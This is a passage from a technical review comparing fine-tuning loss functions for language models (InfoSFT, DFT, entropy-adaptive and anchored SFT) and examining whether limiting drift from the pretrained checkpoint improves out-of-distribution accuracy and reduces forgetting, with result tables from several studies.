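This is lowest when the new probability equals p, which requires u = logit(p) − logit(q). If an expert would choose a word 60% of the time (p = 0.6) and the model gives it 20% (q = 0.2), u should be 0.41 + 1.39 ≈ 1.79. Multiplying the reward u by q turns it into a loss weight, as in the policy gradient.

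Nobody knows p for each token, so InfoSFT uses one average value, p̄, for all of them. Sabbaghi and colleagues estimated p̄ from the probabilities that models gave to the tokens in their own answers. These averaged 0.90 to 0.95 across six combinations of model and dataset. Tokens with probabilities above p̄ would get negative weights, but the researchers set these weights to zero because lowering the probability of words such as "is" and "of" would make the text less fluent.

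The derivation does not work out how to share a limited KL budget among many tokens, despite the phrase "optimal under any KL budget". The best u does not depend on β, so the budget sets only the overall scale of the weights, which the learning rate can also adjust. The proof that InfoSFT beats both SFT and DFT assumes that q is at most p̄/e², or about 0.13, which excludes the in-between tokens that get the most weight. Using a single p̄ is also a rough approximation, since it sets the same target of 0.93 for a forced step in a calculation and for a free choice between two synonyms.

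### InfoSFT in practice

The experiments support InfoSFT better than the proof does. The table gives percentage accuracy with greedy decoding, averaged over three seeds. AMC is a set of 83 competition maths problems, and HumanEval tests models on writing short programs. The models trained on 100,000 maths solutions for the maths tests and on 12,000 code-related answers for HumanEval.

| Model and test | Before | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
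|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 33.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | 34.9 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, HumanEval | 40.9 | 43.0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 39.8 | 39.9 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 65.2 | 66.5 | 69.5 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 15.5 | 27.8 |
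| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | 0.9 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 38.4 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 44.8 |

InfoSFT scored highest in all six maths comparisons. On code, it was about level with DFT for the Qwen models and 3 points better than DFT for Llama.

InfoSFT did worse than SFT when the training answers had an unfamiliar format. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 long solutions that open with a special reasoning marker, which this model would almost never write unprompted. On AMC, two epochs of SFT raised accuracy from 43.7% to 52.4%. InfoSFT reached 47.5% and never learned the marker, while DFT fell to 38.1%. One epoch of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave 50.9%. On the harder AIME problems, this combination scored 20.8%, slightly above the 20.0% from two epochs of SFT.

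To measure forgetting, they taught the same model either chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with several learning rates and one or two epochs. They then averaged its scores on HumanEval, MATH500 and IFEval, a test of following instructions. With a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶ and two epochs, the chemistry results were:

| Method | Chemistry | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2% | 72.7% |
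| DFT | 62.7% | 75.3% |
| InfoSFT | 69.0% | 75.1% |

In this run, InfoSFT learned as much as SFT and forgot roughly as little as DFT. Its advantage was smaller and less consistent across all the settings. At the lowest learning rate, SFT and InfoSFT gave nearly identical results after two epochs.

In the tool-use experiment, an InfoSFT run and an SFT run both scored 67.0% on the new task, but InfoSFT scored 75.0% on earlier abilities and SFT scored 69.8%. Another SFT run scored 66.0% on the new task and 75.2% on earlier abilities. The new-task scores are consistent with a test of about 97 questions, so the two SFT runs could differ by a single question there. The overall pattern favours InfoSFT, but a comparison of any two runs is weak evidence.

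### Strong and weak base models

DFT's success in maths and failure on facts fit a broader pattern. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared loss functions on 8 models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. One family of these losses, (1 − q^α)/α, gives each token a weight of q^α. It becomes ordinary SFT as α approaches 0, and DFT when α = 1. The paper also tested a loss of −q¹⁰, which gives almost no weight to tokens that the model doesn't already expect. A token with q = 0.95 gets 0.60 times the weight of a token with q = 1, and a token with q = 0.5 gets 0.001 times that weight.

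Li and colleagues found that losses favouring likely tokens consistently beat SFT where the base model was strong, and that SFT did best where the model was weak. In between, no loss was consistently best. They define strength by how much relevant material the model saw in pretraining, so the same model can be strong in one subject and weak in another. Choosing the loss by the model's strength is sensible, because an unlikely token is more often noise or a matter of style when the model knows the subject well, and more often what it needs to learn when it doesn't.

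The rule is harder to apply in advance, because models with similar scores before training can respond differently to the same weighting. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, trained two Llama models on the same medical questions. Before training, the 3B model averaged 20.9% and the 8B model 22.6%. Weighting by q gave a higher score than SFT for the smaller model (36.5% against 33.0%) but a much lower one for the larger model (38.6% against 47.4%).

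Something similar happened in maths when Xie and colleagues trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Compared with SFT, weighting by q raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 19.7% to 39.0% but lowered the 7B version's from 40.6% to 32.2%. A developer would probably do better to try both losses on a small run than to guess how strong the base model is.

### Confident disagreement with the label

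Two tokens can have the same q for different reasons. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by entropy, H = −Σ P log P, where P is the model's probability for each possible next token. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens share it equally.

Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.05. The other 0.95 could all go to one rival or be split equally among 19. SFT pushes the correct token up by 0.95 in both cases, but it pushes the single rival down by 0.95 and each of the 19 rivals down by only 0.05. Diao and colleagues call tokens of the first kind "confident conflicts". Their example is a model that would predict "ball" where the label is "truncated icosahedron". They argue that training on such tokens overwrites things the model knew.

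In a pilot experiment, forgetting almost disappeared on the paper's benchmarks when training ignored tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability. The full method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), multiplies each token's loss by the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens, divided by its maximum, log 20. EAFT gives the confident case above a weight of 0.07 and the uncertain one a weight of 1. DFT gives both 0.05, and InfoSFT gives both 0.28.

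Diao and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on 19,000 maths solutions. Each cell gives the average maths score, followed by the average score on three general tests. Both are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3, 81.1 | 43.8, 84.8 | 34.5, 76.6 |
| SFT | 69.4, 76.5 | 66.5, 81.6 | 40.1, 70.6 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 69.0, 79.6 | 53.6, 80.9 | 36.7, 70.5 |
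| FLOW | 69.2, 79.1 | 65.4, 82.4 | 40.4, 71.4 |
| DFT | 63.5, 78.1 | 55.3, 80.7 | 36.4, 68.2 |
| EAFT | 69.3, 80.1 | 65.5, 83.7 | 39.4, 72.7 |

All three models kept the most general ability with EAFT, and scored at most one point lower in maths than with SFT. For Qwen3-4B, most of the gain in general ability came from a single test, CLUEWSC, which tests what pronouns refer to in Chinese. FLOW was within 1.3 points of EAFT on the general tests. With DFT, all three models learned less maths than with SFT and two of them still forgot more, so giving unlikely tokens less weight does not reliably prevent forgetting.

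Confident conflicts also contain useful information. When Diao and colleagues discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the maths score of Qwen3-4B fell to 65.6%, below its score before fine-tuning. They warn against using EAFT to correct outdated facts, since the aim there is to override the model's predictions. EAFT would also preserve any error that the model makes with confidence.

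### Adding an anchor

DFT can move a model a long way from its checkpoint. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the KL divergence from the base model during medical training and found that it grew much larger with DFT than with their own method. They blame a feedback loop in which likely tokens get more weight, become more likely, and so get more weight still. Their remedy, anchored SFT, adds a penalty on drift to the DFT loss:

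DFT loss + λ × KL(base model‖fine-tuned model), with λ = 0.05

They trained Llama-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on maths. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for two sizes of training set.

| Method | Medical, 10,000 | Medical, 100,000 | Maths, 10,000 | Maths, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.38 | 31.38 | 12.61 | 12.61 |
| SFT | 33.37 | 35.71 | 16.73 | 19.15 |
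| SFT with a KL penalty | 30.95 | 31.85 | 16.79 | 19.22 |
| DFT | 29.19 | 38.06 | 27.77 | 26.04 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.03 | 39.98 | 28.75 | 30.50 |

The anchor helped DFT in all four columns, though DFT alone did slightly better with 30,000 maths solutions. The medical gain is surprisingly large, but it shrank with ten times as many questions. Perhaps the training taught the model more about answering multiple-choice questions than about medicine.

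The same kind of penalty did little for SFT, and in the 32B model that Diao and colleagues tested, it lowered the maths score by 13 points without preserving any general ability. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that anchoring chosen tokens helped the model retain more but learn less, with effects that varied between datasets. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) nonetheless describes using anchored SFT, with a coefficient of 0.1, on a model of 744 billion parameters.

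### Weights as choices of target

Xie and colleagues show that all these losses can be written in one form. At each position, training pulls the model towards a target distribution

Q = γ × (all probability on the correct token) + (1 − γ) × π̃

where γ is the trust placed in the label and π̃ says where the rest of the probability should go.

| Method | Trust in the label, γ | Rest of the target, π̃ |
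|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | none |
| DFT | q | the current model |
| EAFT | normalised entropy | the current model |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 1/(1 + λ) | the base model |
| Anchored SFT | q/(q + λ) | the base model |

InfoSFT isn't in their list, but it would fit beside DFT and EAFT once its weights were divided by their maximum of 1.31.

The right-hand column matters most for drift. If π̃ is the current model, that part of the target already matches the model and produces no gradient, so a token weight can slow drift but cannot reverse it. With an anchor, π̃ is the checkpoint, and the pull towards it grows as the model moves away. In anchored SFT with λ = 0.05, a token at q = 0.5 has γ = 0.91, so most of the weight is on the label. At q = 0.01, γ is 0.17 and most of the weight is on the checkpoint.

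Xie and colleagues use the framework to build a new loss, Target-SFT. It sets γ = q, as DFT does, but fills the rest of the target with a blend of the current model's predictions and those of a teacher, usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The model can then still learn when the training token is unlikely, because the target includes the teacher's alternatives. Target-SFT had the best average score in all ten combinations of model and dataset. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and one set of maths solutions, it scored 38.1%, compared with 32.9% for weighting by q and 16.7% for SFT. On medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B, where weighting by q had done badly, it scored 47.7%, about the same as SFT. Target-SFT uses information from the teacher that SFT and DFT lack, but training the model only to imitate the teacher gave lower scores than Target-SFT in every case.

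*Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) changes the training answers instead of the loss. It repeatedly rewrites parts of each expert answer, keeping only versions that preserve the content and favouring those to which the base model assigns higher probability. Models trained with ordinary SFT on the rewritten answers forgot less than models trained on the originals. The rewriting removes many of the unlikely tokens that reflect only style, without giving less weight to those that carry new facts.

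### Improbable tokens and fragile inputs

None of these weights measures fragility, because both q and entropy describe the model's response to a single input. However a user words the question, a model may give the boiling point of an obscure compound a probability of 0.01. That token is improbable but robust, and InfoSFT would give it a small weight. The label of the invented review "Not half bad", with q = 0.8, would get a weight of 0.96 whether or not a typo could flip the prediction.

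If fragility means a change in probability, the tokens that InfoSFT favours may still be somewhat more fragile than average, because a middling probability is easier to move. If an edit adds 0.4 to the correct token's log-odds, q rises from 0.5 to 0.60, but from 0.01 only to 0.015. This is only weak evidence about the SALMAN score, which compares internal representations, and it assumes that an edit moves the log-odds by the same amount in both cases.

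The results on target distributions do apply to SALMAN's weights. Its linear weights also lie between 0 and 1, so in Xie and colleagues' terms they set γ for a whole example and leave π̃ as the current model. Because the weights don't move the target towards the checkpoint, they can reduce drift only by changing how strongly each example affects training. If they do reduce drift, a KL penalty would be a more direct way to achieve that.

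The effect of giving fragile examples more weight probably also depends on the base model. An example can be fragile because the model has learned an unreliable cue or because it has barely learned the subject, and extra weight may help more in one case than the other. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, which used small models on familiar classification tasks, can't distinguish these cases.

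Researchers could measure each token's fragility with little extra work. They would run the model on a question and a slightly edited version, supply the same correct answer both times, and record how much each token's log-probability changed. In a worked solution, a typo in the question might leave most of the words unaffected but cut the probability of one crucial number from 0.9 to 0.3. Weighting tokens by that change would emphasise the number, which SFT, DFT and InfoSFT would all treat as nearly learned.

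## Does staying close to the checkpoint make a model generalise better?

Cheng and colleagues present reduced drift as an advantage of their fragility weights, and anchored SFT penalises drift directly. The usual argument for limiting drift is that pretraining covers far more varied data than any fine-tuning set, so the checkpoint's features should work on many inputs that the fine-tuning set lacks. Fine-tuning adapts those features to a narrow set of examples, so less drift should preserve more of their generality.

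Staying closer to the checkpoint can't always improve generalisation, because an unchanged model has zero drift and has learned nothing from fine-tuning. The argument also combines two separate outcomes, OOD accuracy on the new task and retention of old abilities. The main experiments on OOD accuracy used image models and date from 2021 to 2024, while the newer experiments on language models mostly measured forgetting.

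### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting image models. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the whole model. Linear probing trains only the head, the last layer that turns features into labels, and leaves the features unchanged.

Their theory uses a linear model, and a version with two inputs is enough to show the idea. Suppose the true answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has already found the right feature, x₁ + x₂. The model computes

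v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are 1 at the checkpoint and the head, v, starts at 0. In every training example, x₂ = 0. Linear probing raises v to 2, which gives the right answer for all inputs, including those with a nonzero x₂.

Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until v × b₁ = 2, but b₂ gets no gradient because x₂ is always zero in the training data. The gradient for v is proportional to b₁ and the gradient for b₁ is proportional to v, so with very small steps v² and b₁² rise by the same amount. Training ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The model fits the training data perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

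Stopping early makes this worse, because v rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 and the model's output for (0, 1) rises with it. Starting the head at v = 2, the value found by linear probing, helps because the model then already fits the data and fine-tuning changes nothing.

The error in this example arises because fine-tuning changes the feature for some inputs and not for others, then fits a single head to the changed version. The amount of drift is not the cause, because if b₂ had also risen to 1.60, the feature would have moved further from the checkpoint, yet the model would be right everywhere.

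Kumar and colleagues tested linear probing, fine-tuning and a combination of the two on ten OOD datasets. The table gives each method's average accuracy and its accuracy on two of the OOD tests, in per cent. In DomainNet, models are trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. CIFAR-10.1 is a close imitation of the original CIFAR-10 test set.

| Method | In-distribution average | OOD average | DomainNet (OOD) | CIFAR-10.1 (OOD) |
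|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD tests. It lost on the two that were designed to resemble the training data, and it could also lose when the pretrained features were weaker. Keeping the features fixed therefore seems to help when they are good and the new data are very different. However, the combined method changed the features slightly and had the highest OOD average, so keeping them fixed was not the best option.

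The researchers also measured how far the features moved, using photographs of animals. Fine-tuning moved them by an average distance of 0.0188 on familiar images and 0.0167 on OOD ones, compared with 0.0011 and 0.0009 for the combined method. Fine-tuning changed the features more for familiar images, as the theory predicts, but only by 13%. It is hard to tell whether such a small difference explains why OOD accuracy on this dataset was 77.8% for fine-tuning and 82.6% for the combined method.

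### Averaging a model with its checkpoint

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, controlled drift more directly. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes a model in the ordinary way and then averages its parameters with those of the checkpoint:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where θ₀ is the checkpoint and θ₁ the fine-tuned model. The averaged model's distance from the checkpoint is exactly α times that of the fine-tuned model, so researchers can vary drift without any further training.

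The main experiments used CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a picture without fine-tuning by choosing the caption that fits best, so even α = 0 gives a working classifier. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet (the fine-tuning task) and average accuracy on five OOD versions of ImageNet.

| Model | α | ImageNet | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 0 | 76.6% | 73.4% |
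| Average of the two | 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 86.2% | 68.6% |

Moving the fine-tuned model halfway back to its checkpoint raised OOD accuracy by 8.3 points, and moving it the rest of the way lowered it by 3.5 points. The best distance from the checkpoint is therefore somewhere between zero and the fine-tuned model's distance, at least along the line connecting the two models.

Staying close to the checkpoint may not be the main reason for the gain. Wortsman and colleagues also tried penalising the squared distance from the checkpoint during training, but no penalty strength produced a model as good as the best averaged ones. Averaging also combines two models that make different mistakes. The checkpoint tended to be more confident on OOD images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the more reliable model often determined the answer.

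Averaging helped even when only the last layer was fine-tuned, which left the features unchanged. It raised the OOD average from 72.6% to 75.9%. In that case, averaging the parameters is mathematically the same as averaging the two models' outputs.

Ordinary validation data would not have revealed most of these differences. For a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart but OOD accuracies up to 8 points apart. A weighting scheme that leaves validation accuracy unchanged, as SALMAN did on SST-2, could therefore still raise or lower OOD accuracy.

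### An advantage that fades during fine-tuning

For many image models, accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on a given OOD test very closely. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats this prediction:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from in-distribution accuracy

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked effective robustness from epoch to epoch. In pretrained models it rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, and then disappeared. Models trained from scratch never had a significant amount.

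A loss of effective robustness need not mean a loss of OOD accuracy. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the researchers' prediction formula is roughly

logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.83 × logit(in-distribution accuracy) − 0.47

An in-distribution accuracy of 92% predicts an OOD accuracy of 82.6%, and 95% predicts 87.8%. A model could score 92% in-distribution and 85.0% OOD halfway through fine-tuning, then 95% and 87.8% at the end. Its effective robustness would fall from 2.4 points to zero while its OOD accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Andreassen and colleagues saw both accuracies rise as effective robustness disappeared, so their result is a poor argument for stopping early to get the highest OOD accuracy.

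They didn't measure drift. The timing fits the idea that moving away from the checkpoint destroys an advantage, but many other things change during training. One result also counts against feature drift as the whole explanation. A CLIP model with only its last layer trained on ImageNet had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, an imitation of the original test set, even though its features hadn't changed from the checkpoint.

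Preserving old abilities didn't preserve effective robustness either. When the researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept accuracy at 63%, but didn't help the model retain more of its effective robustness. This is good evidence that forgetting and OOD performance are separate problems.

Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak in effective robustness but lower accuracy than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones. The researchers also tried several schedules that changed the difficulty of the examples during training, but none combined high effective robustness with high final accuracy.

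### Why closeness need not remove a shortcut

One of the models in the study lost its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, suggest a reason for the difference. Pretraining helps when a model has to extrapolate to kinds of input that the fine-tuning data lack, but it does little about biases within those data.

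They prove a version of this for logistic regression, assuming that the training loss has a minimum. If gradient descent runs to convergence, then

final parameters = part fixed by the training data + starting parameters in directions the data don't cover

If every training photograph is from daytime, the starting parameters still influence how the model treats features found only at night. But if most dogs in those photographs are outdoors, the data determine how much the model relies on the background, whatever its starting parameters. Fine-tuning for only a few epochs can leave the model closer to its starting parameters in both cases, so the result applies less strictly there.

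The experiments fit the theory well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. Pretrained models had substantial effective robustness when the test images were upside down or had a tint that never appeared in training. They had almost none when a tint had predicted the label in training but not in the test, or when only the class frequencies changed. Among 55 fine-tuned models with up to a billion parameters, the best had an effective robustness of just 1.8 points on ImageNetV2.

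In CelebA, 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men, so a model trained to predict whether someone is blond can use gender as a shortcut. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset made it hardly more robust than a model trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the same checkpoint on 64 pictures gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Half of the pictures were photographs of women and half were copies with the hair colour changed, so only hair predicted the label.

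Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch but did not measure drift, so the following points about closeness are inferences. If a checkpoint already represents gender clearly, a classifier can use that feature with very little change to the model. A penalty on drift might then favour this shortcut over a better rule that requires new features. The 64 pictures solved the problem by changing which features predicted the label, and giving more weight to exceptions to a shortcut could have a similar effect.

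### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

The case that staying close helps is stronger for old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, with either SFT or on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers sampled from its own current version. They repeated the training with dozens of settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

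Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the checkpoint and the fine-tuned model, measured only on inputs from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. Needing only new-task inputs is convenient because nobody can list all of a large model's old abilities, let alone test them.

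The link was studied more closely in a small experiment with a three-layer network. The network was pretrained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, then fine-tuned to say whether a digit was odd or even. It answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even picture, so many different models could be perfectly accurate. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothes.

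The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting here, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of parameter change and 52% to 55% for distances between internal activations. The weaker result for activations matters for SALMAN because Cheng and colleagues measured drift only in representations. However, they used CKA and STIR, which were not among the measures compared.

In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could also choose how far the new model diverged from the checkpoint. Suppose that, for an even digit, the checkpoint gives the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and splits the remaining 0.50 among the odd labels. The closest fully accurate model doubles each of the five even probabilities. Its KL divergence, measured from the new model to the checkpoint, is log 2 = 0.69. A model that answers "0" for every even digit is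 just as accurate, but its divergence is log 20 = 3.0.

SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning when the researchers drew its labels from the accurate distribution closest to the checkpoint. On-policy training tends towards this distribution by itself, because rewarding all correct answers equally preserves their relative proportions. Ordinary SFT moves the model towards whichever correct answers the dataset contains.

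The researchers also compared representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA that considers only nearby examples. Similarity to the checkpoint was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. Reinforcement learning also led to less forgetting, but a comparison of two training methods can't show whether the greater similarity caused this.

### When a larger divergence causes less forgetting

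*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, SFT raised its score on the puzzle by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised its puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks.

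Their results give less support for KL divergence as a predictor. The table gives the divergence from the checkpoint, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points. "Own answers" means SFT on correct answers that the checkpoint wrote before training, and "teacher's answers" means SFT on correct answers from a larger model.

| Model and new task | Own answers | Teacher's answers | Reinforcement learning |
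|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, following instructions | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7, 25.3 | 1254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, following instructions | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

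Reinforcement learning had the lowest divergence and the smallest drop in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six rows. Divergences also can't be compared across tasks. A divergence of 3.0 on MMLU went with a 14-point drop, while 70.6 on Countdown went with no drop. The overall correlation between divergence and drop was 0.52. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which adds noise.

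They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from the training objective made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Low drift could still be the cause, because Shenfeld and colleagues also trained without a penalty and their models stayed close to the checkpoint.

SFT can provide part of the same benefit. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new training answers at the start of every epoch, SFT caused little or no forgetting. Using answers written only once, by the original checkpoint, was not enough to achieve this. Those answers are close to the checkpoint's own behaviour, but the model can still move far from the checkpoint while training on them.

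### Forgetting from correct answers

One possible reason that training on correct answers damages abilities the model already had is that the model also learns the style of the answers. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to "What is 2 + 2?", but a model whose teacher always writes "four" learns to prefer that wording as well as learning the fact. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (October 2026), Liang, Jin and colleagues prove that learning such a preference can be enough to cause forgetting in a simple classifier.

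In their model, there are two possible meanings, each with several styles, and the classifier outputs the answer with the highest score. The score has two parts:

score = score for the meaning + adjustment for the style

For the same model and input, SFT and reinforcement learning change the meaning part in the same direction. Reinforcement learning gives every correct style the same reward, so if the style adjustments start at zero, they stay at zero. SFT raises the adjustment for the style the teacher uses most often, and this change carries over to inputs from earlier tasks.

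Suppose that on an old task a model scores the right meaning 1.0 and the wrong one 0.8. If new training adds 0.5 to the wrong meaning when it is written in one style, that answer scores 1.3. The model then gives the wrong answer, even though it still scores the right meaning higher.

The proof requires that the inputs of the new task have a nonzero average and that the teacher's preference be stronger for one meaning than for the other. The error is also temporary, and returns to zero if SFT continues for long enough with small steps. In simulations of eight tasks in a row, the gap between the methods disappeared when the teacher had no preferred style or the inputs averaged zero, as long as the researchers averaged out sampling noise. With only 25 examples per task, reinforcement learning also made errors, though fewer than SFT.

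In this model, the direction of drift matters more than its size. To learn, the classifier has to change along the direction that separates the two meanings, and that change is harmless, so Liang, Jin and colleagues measure only the parameter change outside that direction. The mechanism probably matters little in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because the label "positive" on a film review leaves no choice of wording. It could matter a great deal for fine-tuning on long written answers, where unlikely tokens often reflect style.

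### Correlation and cause

The table compares how these studies measured drift, whether they controlled it, and what outcome they tested.

| Study | Measure of drift | Control over drift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | distance between features | changed through the training method | OOD accuracy |
| Wortsman and colleagues | distance between parameters | set directly by averaging | OOD accuracy |
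| Andreassen and colleagues | none | none | effective robustness |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | none | none | effective robustness |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | mainly KL on the new task | set in the digit experiment, observed in language models | old abilities |
| Chen and colleagues | KL on the new task | observed | old abilities |
| Liang, Jin and colleagues | parameter change unrelated to meaning | changed through the training method | old tasks |
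| Cheng and colleagues | CKA and STIR | observed | in-distribution accuracy |

Two of the experiments set drift on purpose, but each also changed something else. Averaging with the checkpoint also combines two models' predictions. Choosing labels close to the checkpoint's own distribution also removes arbitrary preferences among correct answers, and this may have protected the old task. Where researchers only observed drift, a third factor could explain the link. For example, a low learning rate can reduce both drift and forgetting because the model learns less.

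The results for KL divergence do not automatically transfer to CKA, since either measure can change a lot while the other barely moves.

A direct test would separate the effect of the example weights from the effect of staying close to the checkpoint. Researchers would first use linear probing to give GPT-2's checkpoint an output layer for film reviews. They would then fine-tune one copy of this model with SALMAN weights and another with equal weights, and average each copy's parameters with the starting model's at several values of α. If the SALMAN-weighted model had higher OOD accuracy than the equally weighted one at the same distance from the starting model, closeness alone could not explain its advantage. Researchers could also test the same models on ordinary text prediction to see which had kept more of GPT-2's old abilities.
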